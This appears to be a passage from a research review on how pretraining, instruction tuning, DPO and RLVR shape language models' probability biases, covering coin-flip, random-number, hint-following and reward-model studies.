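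Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, compared six tuned models with people, who switch between heads and tails about 60% of the time when making up coin flips. GPT-4 and Gemma 2 switched even more often. At temperature 0, where a model picks its most probable next token, GPT-4 often switched on every flip. Even at higher temperatures, most models switched about five times in eight flips, compared with the 3.5 expected by chance. GPT-3.5 was less regular and sometimes produced long runs.

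Formatting alone could reverse the result. The 8B version of Llama 3 had an alternation rate of 0.65 with spaces between the Hs and Ts, but 0.38 without them. GPT-4's rate fell less, from 0.68 to 0.60.

The models are probably not copying series of coin flips from their training text, where such series are very rare. Van Koevering and Kleinberg found only 13 series, with 161 flips in total, in 115,000 documents from a statistics forum. Llama 3.1 also alternated often in a task without coins, reaching an alternation rate of 0.80 when assigning patients at random to a treatment or control group. These results suggest that the models learned a general pattern for random-looking sequences, but they cannot show which stage of training produced it.

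### Predicting the flip after a streak

Van Koevering and Kleinberg tested five of their models for the gambler's fallacy more directly, by showing each one a streak and reading off the probability it gave to heads on the next flip.

| Model | After one head | After one tail | After four heads | After four tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.1% | 99.6% | 0.1% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.6% | 60.5% | 57.1% | 53.0% |
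| Gemma 2 | 54.8% | 57.0% | 26.7% | 21.0% |
| Llama 3 | 49.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 61.5% | 51.0% | 74.4% | 47.3% |

Only GPT-4 showed the pattern expected from the gambler's fallacy, giving heads a lower probability after four heads than after four tails. Gemma 2 favoured tails after both streaks. It gave heads a 26.7% probability after four heads and an even lower one after four tails, so the 26.7% is not a sign of the fallacy. The two Llama models leaned towards continuing the streak, although Llama 3 alternates too often in the series it writes.

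Even GPT-4 may not be treating tails as due. A gambler who thinks tails is due should become surer of it as a streak of heads grows. GPT-4 was as certain of tails after one head as after four, as we would expect if it were following an alternating pattern. GPT-3.5 leaned towards a reversal after one flip but not after four. A streak can also be a reason to doubt that the coin is fair, as in Dorst's defence of the gambler's fallacy.

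All five of these models were tuned, but Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested base models and tuned versions on predicting flips of biased coins. Every model initially leaned towards heads. When the prompt stated the coin's bias, the base models largely ignored it and kept heads at roughly 60–80%, much as Laubrock's base models underused a stated base rate. The tuned models did somewhat better, especially with coins that always landed the same way.

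When the prompt listed earlier flips instead, the models' predictions moved towards the proportions in the list. To measure how much recent flips counted, Gupta and colleagues used a series of flips in which the probability of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. They fitted a formula in which each flip's weight shrinks by a constant factor with each new flip. In these fits, the latest flip's share of the total weight rose with tuning from 12% to 53% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 51% to 69% in Gemma 2 2B, but fell from 31% to 9% in Mistral 7B.

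A model that gives more weight to the latest flip predicts that it will recur, which is the opposite of the gambler's fallacy. But these coins were biased, so it was correct to base predictions on earlier flips. To test for the fallacy, a researcher would have to tell the base and tuned versions that the coin is fair, then compare their predictions after streaks of heads and streaks of tails.

### Random numbers and a preference for 7

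West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned versions, each in two sizes (8 billion and 70 billion parameters). One was Meta's Llama-Instruct. The other three were successive stages of Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe that applies instruction tuning, then DPO, then RLVR.

Each model picked a whole number from 0 to 10 in separate prompts until it had given 1,500 valid answers. The base models came fairly close to an even spread, although 7 was already their most common answer. All the tuned versions strongly preferred 7, and Llama-Instruct chose it most of the time. The instruction-tuned Tulu model was the least uneven of the tuned versions. Raising the temperature did not fix the imbalance, because much of the added randomness produced invalid answers.

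A model that favours 7 does not necessarily have the gambler's fallacy, since in separate prompts there is no earlier outcome to react to. In a list, a fixed preference for 7 produces extra repeats, while the gambler's fallacy produces fewer. Both could still come from representativeness, if 7 seems more typical of a random number than 0 or 10 does.

West and Potts also asked for lists of ten numbers. In ten random draws from 0 to 10, three repeats is the most common result, and only about 1 list in 650 has none. The base models' lists most often had three repeats, while those from every tuned version most often had none. This is much closer to the gambler's fallacy, because a number becomes less likely once it has come up. A tuned model may also have taken the request to mean ten different numbers, as in a lottery. The instruction-tuned model was again closer to true randomness than the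 other tuned versions.

Avoiding repeats can make a model look more random than it is. In the 70B models, chi-squared, a standard measure of how unevenly the numbers were spread across all the lists, fell from 29.2 in the base model to 18.3 in the final Tulu version. A researcher who counted only how often each number appeared would conclude that tuning had made the model more random. In the 8B models, however, chi-squared rose from 13.9 to 129.1.

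The same tuned model can favour one number when it picks a single number and avoid repeats when it writes a list. Similarly, in Van Koevering and Kleinberg's tests, Llama 3 answered "heads" to all 660 requests for a single flip at temperatures up to 1, but in longer series it alternated more often than a fair coin would.

### Games that punish predictability

West and Potts then had the models play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that read their probabilities for the next move and chose the best reply. The score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. A perfectly random player would score 0 in rock-paper-scissors and 71.4 in hide-and-seek, because a player who picks a hiding place at random usually escapes the seeker.

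| Stage | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| After instruction tuning | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| After DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| After RLVR | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |

Comparing the scores before and after DPO isolates the effect of preference fine-tuning, which few studies do. DPO lowered all four scores, by 9.5 to 36.4 points. Instruction tuning lowered the score more than DPO did in hide-and-seek and less in rock-paper-scissors, while RLVR changed the scores little. The drop from the base model to the instruction-tuned model is less certain because their prompts were formatted differently.

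The scores do not show which fault made the models predictable. This opponent beats both a player who always hides in the same place and one who never uses the same place twice. In rock-paper-scissors, the tuned models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. West and Potts compare this to people growing more confident after a good result, which is not the gambler's fallacy.

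### Favourite answers at each stage

*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often one answer dominated at each of the four released stages of Olmo 3 7B. The researchers wrote 4,442 open requests, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", and gave each one to the model 30 times. They counted an answer as dominant if it made up at least 20 of the 30 replies. One answer dominated in 17.8% of requests after pretraining, 35.8% after instruction tuning, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after RLVR.

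They also put each request into 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. The instruction-tuned model chose the monarch every time when asked directly and 93% of the time in these situations. Most favourites were less stable. Of the 33.7-point rise between pretraining and RLVR, 30.9 points came from favourites that largely vanished when the question was reworded. Tuning therefore mostly added preferences that depended on how the question was worded.

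Tuning can also change a model's most frequent answer. The pretrained model returned 1 every time it was prompted for a random number. The instruction-tuned model returned 42 in 73% of replies, but in only 13% when the question was reworded. Its training data include a request for a random number with 42 as the reply, though Vo and colleagues could trace only a small fraction of most frequent answers to a single training example.

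The 10.4-point rise at the DPO stage is good evidence that preference fine-tuning makes a model's choices more concentrated. However, the exact percentages depend on the sampling temperature of 0.6, which makes likely answers even more likely. If a model gives one answer a probability of 45% and eleven others 5% each, the first answer comes up 78% of the time at this temperature. A small increase in certainty can therefore push many answers over the cutoff.

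In theory, RLHF could produce this effect from a mild preference among raters. Suppose a model starts with an equal chance of picking each number from 0 to 10, and raters prefer 7 over each other number 70% of the time. By the formula for the ideal tuned model, the probability of 7 rises from 9% to 19% at strength 1 and to 56% at strength 3. Neither West and Potts nor Vo and colleagues tested whether raters have such a preference.

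### Stating a distribution without following it

*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) studied a small tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For five of six common types of distribution, the model almost always named the type and its parameters correctly, but its choices were far from the distribution it had named. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Larger models did no better on unfamiliar distributions, and the best change to the prompt or the sampling settings removed only 19% of the error.

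It is unclear whether tuning causes this gap. Arabi et al. cite two 2026 studies (Gu et al.; Jang et al.) as evidence that post-training moves a model's choices further from the stated distribution. But in Gupta et al.'s experiment, the tuned models followed a stated coin bias somewhat better than the base models did. A base model may spread its choices more evenly because it ignores the instructions, which helps when the task calls for an even spread but otherwise hurts.

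Ordinary preference fine-tuning is poorly suited to closing the gap, because it scores each answer separately and no single coin flip is wrong. Arabi and colleagues instead scored each answer against a group of the model's other answers:

reward = 2 × (target probability of the answer − its share of the other answers)

If 68% of the other answers are heads and the target is 0.5%, another answer of heads receives a reward of −1.35 and an answer of tails receives +1.35. Training with this reward reduced the probability of heads from 67.8% to 4.1%, which is still about eight times the target. It also removed 36% of the error on types of distribution that were not in the training data, and it did not noticeably reduce the model's general abilities.

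*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports similar improvements after fine-tuning 12 models on artificial mathematical distributions. The gains carried over to new distributions and to requests in ordinary language. Tuning can therefore make a model's random choices more accurate when the training targets the whole distribution of answers.

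## Tracing biases to pretraining, instruction tuning or preference learning

Comparing a base model with the finished chatbot shows that post-training changed something, but not which stage did it. To find the stage, researchers can change one part of training, such as the instruction data, while keeping the rest fixed, or test the same model after every stage. Recent experiments of both kinds suggest that the base model strongly influences which biases appear after instruction tuning, and that preference fine-tuning can skew a model's prediction of a fair coin. Of their main results, only the coin result concerns a probability. None of the experiments tests the conjunction fallacy, base-rate neglect or the gambler's fallacy, so we have to infer how training stages affect these fallacies from what they can do to other biases.

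### Swapping the instruction data

*Instructed to Bias* left open whether tuned models get their biases from the instruction data or from something already in the base model. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this by tuning each of two base models on both its own instruction data and the other's, a method they call cross-tuning. They chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B because instruction tuning had pushed some of their biases in opposite directions.

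| Bias | OLMo base → tuned | T5 base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → −0.13 | 0.09 → 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 → −0.32 | −0.03 → 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.03 → 0.39 |

Tuning raised all three scores in T5 but lowered two of them below zero in OLMo. A negative score means that the model is biased in the opposite direction from people. For example, after tuning, OLMo did worse on valid arguments when the conclusion was believable than when it was not.

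If the instruction data cause the difference, OLMo should behave like T5 after being tuned on T5's data. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between a user and an assistant, while T5's dataset, Flan, contains more than 1,000 language tasks written as single questions and answers. Itzhak and colleagues tuned both base models on each dataset, using three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. This gave 12 tuned models.

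They then measured 32 biases in each model, including anchoring and loss aversion, each on a scale from −1 to 1. The 32 scores form the model's bias vector, a point in 32-dimensional space. Models with similar biases lie close together.

The silhouette score is one measure of whether the points group by base model or by instruction data. It compares a model's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the other group. A score of 1 means tight groups that are far apart, and 0 means no separation. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. A clustering algorithm that sorted the models into two groups without knowing how they were trained also scored 0.104.

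Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. It clearly ranks above instruction data, but grouping models by either factor separates them only slightly. On average, models with different base models were 12% further apart in their biases than models that shared one, and the difference for instruction data was 4%. Most of the variation between models came from neither the base model nor the instruction data.

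The biases also differ greatly from one another, which the average does not show. The table gives the mean over the three seeds for belief bias, the certainty effect and the two listed biases closest to the three fallacies. Those two are the availability heuristic, which is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and conservatism, which is changing one's beliefs too little in response to new evidence.

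| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 data | OLMo, Flan data | T5, Tulu-2 data | T5, Flan data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Availability heuristic | 0.19 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Conservatism | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Belief bias fits the conclusion very well, since swapping the data changed the score by 0.02 or 0.03, while swapping the base model changed it by about 0.3. Conservatism does not fit, because OLMo scored clearly above zero in two of its three runs on Flan (0.14 and 0.25) and in none of its runs on Tulu-2. For this bias, the instruction data seem to have mattered at least as much as the base model. Conservatism is in a sense the reverse of base-rate neglect because it gives too much weight to the starting estimate and too little to the new evidence. A study of base-rate neglect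 could therefore find either pattern.

Bias scores can also vary with the random seed used in training. The three OLMo models tuned on Tulu-2 differed only in their seed, yet they scored −0.15, −0.02 and 0.16 on the certainty effect, and −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. Most comparisons of a base model with its chatbot use the single version that the developer released, and another run of the same training might have given the opposite result.

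Differences attributed to pretraining may also come from architecture or size, because OLMo and T5 differ in both as well as in the text they learned from. To save computing power, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. This may preserve more of the base model's behavior than full tuning does. T5 scored 0.50 on belief bias for valid arguments after its original tuning, but only 0.10 after LoRA tuning on the same kind of data. Still, six fully tuned models that other groups had built on Llama 2 and Mistral also clustered more strongly by base model (silhouette score 0.096) than by instruction data (0.014).

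Even if the conclusion is right, base models may not show the biases themselves. OLMo's score for belief bias on invalid arguments was zero before tuning and 0.53 after. Itzhak and colleagues suppose that pretraining leaves a latent bias that tuning brings out, but they did not measure the latent bias directly.

A more basic limit is that the experiment did not test preference fine-tuning. All the tuning was supervised, with no comparisons by raters. The same design would work for preference data. A researcher could tune two instruction-tuned models on each other's preference pairs, with several seeds, and measure the three fallacies instead of the 32 biases.

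### Why the chat format misleads

If tuning brings out something latent, a base model should show it when asked in the right way. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found such a case in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, which tests how models follow misleading hints. (This is a different Gupta from the one behind the coin-flip predictions.) They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards a wrong option. The hints included a user's remark ("I think the answer is B"), an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and a fake earlier answer that the prompt attributed to the model. These experiments don't test judgments of probability, but they show how easily a comparison of base and tuned models can go wrong.

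Their main measure is how often a model switches to the wrong option once the hint appears, counting only questions it answers correctly without the hint. The table shows this rate for six base models and their tuned versions, first with both given plain text and then with both given the chat format.

| Model | Plain text: base | Plain text: tuned | Chat format: base | Chat format: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
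| Gemma 2 2B | 70% | 62% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71% | 25% | 2% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 58% | 0% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51% | 19% | 46% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 25% | 8% | 20% | 15% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33% | 43% | 19% | 77% |

In the chat format, tuning seems to make four of the six models much more gullible. In plain text, tuning made four models significantly less gullible, and only OLMo 2 got worse. (OLMo 2's increase was not significant when the researchers scored the text it wrote instead of the probabilities it gave to the option letters.)

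The base models cause the discrepancy. In the chat format, four of them got only 11–16% of the questions right without a hint. A model that gets a question wrong without a hint has no correct answer to abandon, so it appears unaffected by hints. The Llama base model never switched its answer on the 40 questions available for the chat comparison, but it switched on three quarters of the 173 available in plain text.

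The same thing could happen with a fallacy. Suppose a base model makes the conjunction error on 80% of questions in plain text, but in the chat format it picks an option at random and so errs on 50%. If the tuned model errs on 70%, a researcher who used only the chat format would report that tuning raised the error rate by 20 percentage points, when it might have lowered the plain-text rate by 10. These numbers are invented, but base models that answer at random are common enough to make this mistake likely.

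A fair test of the three fallacies would need several precautions:

- Both models should read identical plain text. Results in the chat format are still worth having, since people use chatbots that way, but they belong in a separate comparison.
- Each question that invites the error needs a twin that does not, such as a conjunction question with an irrelevant detail or a base-rate problem with no description of the person. If the base model fails the twins, its error rate on the real questions means little.
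- The options should appear in both orders, because some base models favour a position whatever it contains.
- Researchers who read a model's answer from its probabilities should check it against what the model writes. In Gupta and colleagues' checks, the two agreed on 94–100% of prompts for most tuned models, but on only 60–93% for base models in plain text.

Laubrock's test of base-rate use met the first condition, which is one reason to trust its results.

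### How little tuning it takes

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that respond to hints. An attention head is a small component of the model that picks out earlier words and passes on information from them. For each question where a hint had changed the answer, the researchers replaced the outputs of eight heads with the outputs those heads had produced without the hint. In three tuned models, this restored the correct answer on 69–92% of these questions, compared with at most 8% for eight heads chosen at random. The same few heads processed all four types of hint.

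These heads seem to predate tuning. When the researchers replaced some of the main heads' weights in a tuned model with the base model's, the model followed hints about as often as before (81–82% of the time, up from 80%). Because they replaced only some of the weights, this does not rule out every change tuning might have made to the heads.

They then tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint. On questions chosen without regard to any model's answers, a hint in the chat format raised the model's probability for the wrong option by an average of 6 percentage points before this tuning and 47 points after it. A version tuned on 939,000 examples showed the same 47-point increase. On separate questions, chosen because hints had led another tuned model to wrong answers, even tuning on 200 examples of computer code produced a similar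 rate of hint-following.

Some of the effect appears without any training beyond pretraining. When the researchers placed eight harmless exchanges between a user and an assistant before the question, the hint's effect on the base model rose from 6 to 14 points. With the same text but no user and assistant labels, the effect was 4 points.

The examples taught the model to answer in the chat format. They contained no hints, so they can't have taught it to follow them. The model already followed hints in plain text, and this habit carried over to the chat format. A fallacy could appear in the same way after preference fine-tuning, even if no rater had rewarded it.

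### A later stage can strengthen a bias without any raters

The same researchers tracked hint-following through the later training stages of Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. In 13 tests, covering five models and several sets of questions, they compared the versions just before and after RLVR, the last stage. The hint's effect grew in 12 tests, by 0.9 to 11.6 percentage points, and 11 of these increases were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model, in which RLVR had changed the weights 1/45 as much as in the 8-billion-parameter one.

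Raters take no part in RLVR, so their choices at that stage can't explain the increase in hint-following. A researcher who compared only the instruction-tuned model with the finished one would have seen the increase and might well have attributed it to the preference data used in between. The study provides less evidence about DPO itself. Zephyr, the only model tested just before and just after DPO, became 4.9 points more responsive to hints, which was not statistically significant.

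To find out what RLVR had changed, the researchers swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the versions of each model from before and after RLVR. When the hint was a suggested answer, the swap moved each version 61–73% of the way towards the other in the two models tested. RLVR had apparently changed how strongly the models attended to things they could already pick out.

Different tuning recipes can produce very different behavior from the same base model. Meta's tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B was 15 or 16 percentage points less responsive to hints than Tulu 3, which starts from the same base. In cross-tuning experiments, the base model influenced a model's overall pattern of biases more than the instruction data did, but tuning could still have a large effect on any one bias.

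When the finished and DPO versions of Tulu 3 8B reasoned before answering, the share of arithmetic questions on which they gave in to a hint fell from 84% to 10%. On general knowledge questions, it fell only from 92% to 64%. Reasoning lets a model recompute a sum, but it can't recompute a fact that way. By analogy, reasoning should protect a model better on the mammogram problem, which has a formula and all the numbers, than on the unfamiliar case, where it has to estimate a base rate from memory. Nobody has tested this prediction on the same models.

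### A coin that favours the harmless task

Preference fine-tuning had a clear effect of its own in a test that does involve a probability. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026), the user writes that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks the model must do. One task is harmless, such as calculating the chance of rolling a total of 7 with two dice, and the other is harmful, such as planning a terrorist attack. The message stops just before the result, and the researcher measures the probabilities the model assigns to "heads" and "tails" as the next word.

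The score is the probability of the outcome that leads to the harmless task minus the probability of the outcome that leads to the harmful one, so a fair coin scores 0. Nguyen combined ten harmless tasks with ten harmful ones and varied both the order of the tasks and which side of the coin led to which task, so a general bias toward "heads" cancels out.

OLMo 3 has public versions from every training stage, in two pipelines. In the Instruct pipeline, which produces an ordinary chatbot, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 0.10, meaning it gave the harmless outcome a probability of 55%. Instruction tuning left the score about the same. DPO raised it to 0.40, a probability of 70%, and RLVR did not change it when the input was plain text. In the Think pipeline, which produces a reasoning model, the score stayed near the base model's value at every stage, including DPO.

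Both pipelines used DPO, but on different preference pairs. The Instruct pairs rank chat responses, so they reward good conduct by an assistant. The Think pairs compare a strong reasoning model's output with a weak one's on reasoning tasks, so they reward better reasoning. Nguyen infers that the bias comes from preferences about an assistant's conduct, not from DPO itself.

This is a reasonable reading, but the pipelines also differ in other ways, including their instruction data, and there is only one model of each kind. Swapping the two sets of preference pairs between the pipelines would settle the question. If Nguyen is right, asking whether "DPO" or "RLHF" causes a fallacy is too vague, because the answer depends on which responses the pairs favour. With the same algorithm and optimisation strength, base-rate neglect could decrease if the pairs favour careful working and increase if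 they favour confident, vivid answers.

The result also supports the idea that tuning can shift a probability as a side effect, since a preference for harmless tasks has no bearing on how a coin lands. Supervised tuning can have the same effect. When Nguyen tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had tuned on reckless advice about sport or money, the coin probabilities leaned towards the harmful task instead, with scores of −0.14 and −0.17.

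This looks more like wishful thinking, in which the model predicts the outcome that the assistant would prefer. It is not the gambler's fallacy, because there is no earlier flip to react to. Even "wishful thinking" may be too strong, because the model is predicting what a user will type and was not asked for the chance of heads. If asked, it might well answer 50%.

The model's internal predictions make it harder to tell whether DPO added the bias or revealed it. Nguyen examined what the model would have predicted if processing had stopped at each layer. The base model's score rose to 0.31 late in the network before the final layers reduced it to 0.10. Instruction tuning largely erased this internal bias without changing the output, and DPO then restored it to a higher peak of about 0.60. Two versions of a model that give the same answers can therefore differ in how readily the next training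 stage will change them.

Other biases in the OLMo 3 family appear earlier in training. For example, the favourite answers that Vo and colleagues studied had already become much more common after instruction tuning.

### Moral advice that changes with the wording

The best-known support for the claim that chatbot tuning itself introduces biases is *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which compared chatbots with people on realistic moral dilemmas. The chatbots had a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting. They also tended to answer "no" however a question was worded, so rewording it could reverse their advice.

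404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives figures for both effects. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. Four leading models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. When the researchers asked about doing something and then about not doing it, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

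Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. They used the base model, a version tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which was tuned on people's choices in experiments (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). Only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases.

Centaur makes this more convincing than a comparison of two models alone. A base model may seem unbiased because it barely answers the question, but Centaur had learned to answer such questions and did not show the biases either, so not all tuning produces them. The content of the training data seems to determine the result, as with the two OLMo pipelines.

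The comparison can't show which part of chatbot tuning is responsible, because the chatbot version had been through all of Meta's post-training. The paper says that the biases "likely arise" from fine-tuning for chatbot applications. In an interview with Dolan, Maier went further, saying that efforts to align the model had induced them. The paper's wording is safer, because the comparison covers only one model family and no intermediate stages. The study also has no direct bearing on errors of probability, because omission bias concerns what to do rather than how likely something is.

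Maier's explanation of how such biases survive development does apply to some conjunction errors. In the same interview, Maier argued that asking people how good a model's responses are is not enough to detect the biases. A rater normally sees two answers to one question and cannot tell from either that the model would have given the opposite advice if the user had phrased the question differently. Similarly, if a model says there is a 10% chance that Linda is a feminist bank teller, the answer may look sensible, and the rater cannot know that in another conversation the same model would put the chance that she is a bank teller at 5%.

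## What raters reward, and what reward models learn from them

Raters pass a fallacy on to a model only if they prefer answers that contain it and the reward model learns that preference. Researchers could test both conditions by showing raters two answers to the mammogram problem, one reaching 9% and the other 90%, and recording which they prefer. They could then check which answer a reward model trained on such choices scores higher. No published study seems to have done this for conjunctions, base rates or streaks. Horter and colleagues studied how biased raters affect tuning, but they simulated the biased choices.

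This link is therefore unmeasured. The indirect evidence comes from studies in which psychologists asked people to judge arguments about probability, and from tests of what raters and reward models favour in general.

### Which arguments people find convincing

The closest thing to a direct test is a study from more than 40 years ago, in which Tversky and Kahneman gave 58 students the description of Linda and two arguments. One was that she is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller but some bank tellers are not feminists. The other was that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller, because she resembles an active feminist more than a bank teller. The second argument is invalid, but 65% of the students found it more convincing.

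Choosing the more convincing of two arguments is much like a rater's job. If raters chose as these students did, the formula for the ideal tuned model would raise a fallacy rate from 40% to 55% at strength 1. But the sample is small (the 95% confidence interval is roughly 53–76%), the students had no guidelines asking them to reward accuracy, and the Linda problem was designed to elicit the error. The share of students who preferred the fallacious argument is also lower than the 85% at the same university who chose the feminist bank teller when they saw no arguments, perhaps because reading the valid argument changed some minds.

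The evidence on base rates is more encouraging. In *Prompting deliberation increases base-rate use*, Obrecht and Chesney (2016) gave 438 students problems like the following. A study includes 997 nurses and 3 doctors. Paul, a participant drawn at random, lives in a beautiful home in a posh suburb and invests a lot of time in his career. Is he a nurse or a doctor? Before answering, some students rated the strength of an argument based on the numbers, an argument based on the description, or both, from 1 (extremely strong) to 7 (extremely weak).

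Students who saw both arguments rated the base-rate argument as stronger than the argument from the description (2.68 against 3.32), but these averages include problems in which the base rates and the description pointed to the same answer. When the two conflicted, students who went with the description tended to rate the argument from the description as stronger (2.84 against 3.27). Students who were better with numbers rated the base-rate argument more highly.

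People can therefore accept that base rates are good evidence in general and still prefer the stereotype in a particular case. But judging the arguments changed some answers. On a scale from 1 (very confident in the stereotype) to 6 (very confident in the base rate), students who had not rated a base-rate argument averaged 2.57, and those who had averaged 2.91. Both averages are below the midpoint of 3.5 and so favor the stereotype, but raters who compare two answers may neglect base rates less than people who answer alone.

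### Recognising an answer they would not have produced

Raters can reward a correct solution to a problem they couldn't solve themselves. When Tversky and Kahneman confronted 24 physicians with their own conjunction errors, the physicians didn't defend them, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. Students without statistical training were less troubled. One accepted the conjunction rule but said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." Raters are also asked for their opinions, so they may recognise the rule and still not apply it.

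Short explanations can greatly improve people's answers to reasoning problems. Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Adieu Bias*, tested 147 French speakers on base-rate problems, conjunction problems and an arithmetic puzzle. One group solved three practice problems of each type and read a plain explanation after each. Its share of correct final answers on new problems rose from 51.5% to 84.2%, averaged over the three types. A group that solved the same practice problems without explanations went from 42.8% to 44.2%.

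But the explanations identified the correct answer and the common mistake, whereas a rater sees two answers, each presented as correct, and has to work out which one is right.

Explanation helps less on harder problems. *Individual differences in reasoning* (Stanovich and West, 2000) describes experiments with the taxicab problem and with a medical test for a condition that affects 1 person in 1,000. The test always detects the condition but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people, so someone who tests positive has just under a 2% chance of having it. Arguments for the correct answer did little to move people towards it on either problem. People who ignored the base rate also scored higher on cognitive ability than those who gave the Bayesian answer, so hiring more able raters would not necessarily help. Lessons that turn percentages into counts worked much better on Gigerenzer's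 gynaecologists, but those lessons were a training course, whereas a rater would see only a paragraph of explanation in one of two competing answers.

Explanations can also make wrong answers more persuasive. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people rated a model's answer more highly and adopted it more often when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), which used multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, a supporting argument raised people's ratings of implausible answers. But it lowered their ratings of highly plausible correct answers, perhaps because arguing for something obvious makes it seem doubtful.

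A worked solution that reaches 9% might therefore beat a bare "90%". It has less advantage over a reply with the explanation that a woman with a positive result has a 90% chance of having cancer because the test detects 90% of cancers. The second comparison is probably more realistic, since two answers from the same chatbot are likely to include similar amounts of explanation.

### Errors that raters overlook

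In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), raters gave each answer an overall score and marked specific faults, and the researchers used a regression to estimate how much each fault affected the score. Factual errors and inconsistencies lowered the score, but much less than some other faults did. The study also found that assertive wording made raters less likely to notice factual errors.

Asking raters to check for errors separately only partly solves the problem. Raters struggled to judge factual accuracy and self-contradiction separately from an answer's overall quality, and the researchers suspect that first impressions influenced their marks for specific errors. They suggest training raters and giving them precise instructions and several examples.

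All three fallacies produce errors that are easy to miss. In the mammogram problem, for example, "90%" is wrong, but it looks like an ordinary number and reads well in a confident sentence, so raters plausibly let such errors through. But if raters simply don't notice an error, their choices won't train the reward model to favour either the wrong answer or the correct one.

### Where reward models depart from people

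A reward model can also give higher scores to features that its raters don't prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and used a language model to write two versions of an answer to each, differing mainly in how much of the feature they had. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. Paid online workers judged four of the features, and the researchers judged vagueness because most of those questions were technical.

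They then scored the same pairs with four public reward models, all trained on one collection of preference data.

| Feature added to the answer | Reward models preferred the altered answer | People preferred the altered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| List formatting | 89.5% | About as often |
| Agreement with the user | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

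People liked lists as much as the reward models did, so the models did not exaggerate every human taste. People and models differed most on length, jargon and vagueness, which people mostly disliked when nothing else changed. After the researchers removed ties and split votes, about 90 pairs remained for length and for jargon. The human figures could therefore be off by up to 10 percentage points, but the gaps between people and models are much larger than that.

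The training data suggest how this happens. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. They may have chosen it because it was also more expert or more complete. A reward model that can't separate jargon from these qualities may learn to give higher scores to jargon itself.

A fallacy could enter a reward model the same way, without any rater preferring it. If good answers in the training data tend to be vivid and specific, the reward model may learn to favour such answers, and then score "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". But not all the known biases of reward models would encourage fallacies. A bias towards length favours the longer description of Linda, a bias towards vagueness favours the shorter one, and a bias towards lists should favour an answer that counts true and false positives step by step. We can't predict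 from these results whether a reward model will favour the correct answer to a probability question.

The researchers also reduced the unwanted preferences by adding 1,500 pairs in which the rejected answer was deliberately long, vague or full of jargon, and training the reward models further. The preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human figure, and the preference for length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%. Performance on a general test of reward models fell by only about 0.9%.

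The same design could supply the missing evidence on fallacies. The altered answer would keep the original's tone, length and layout but change the figure from 9% to 90%, and the reasoning to match.

### Biases that reward models inherit

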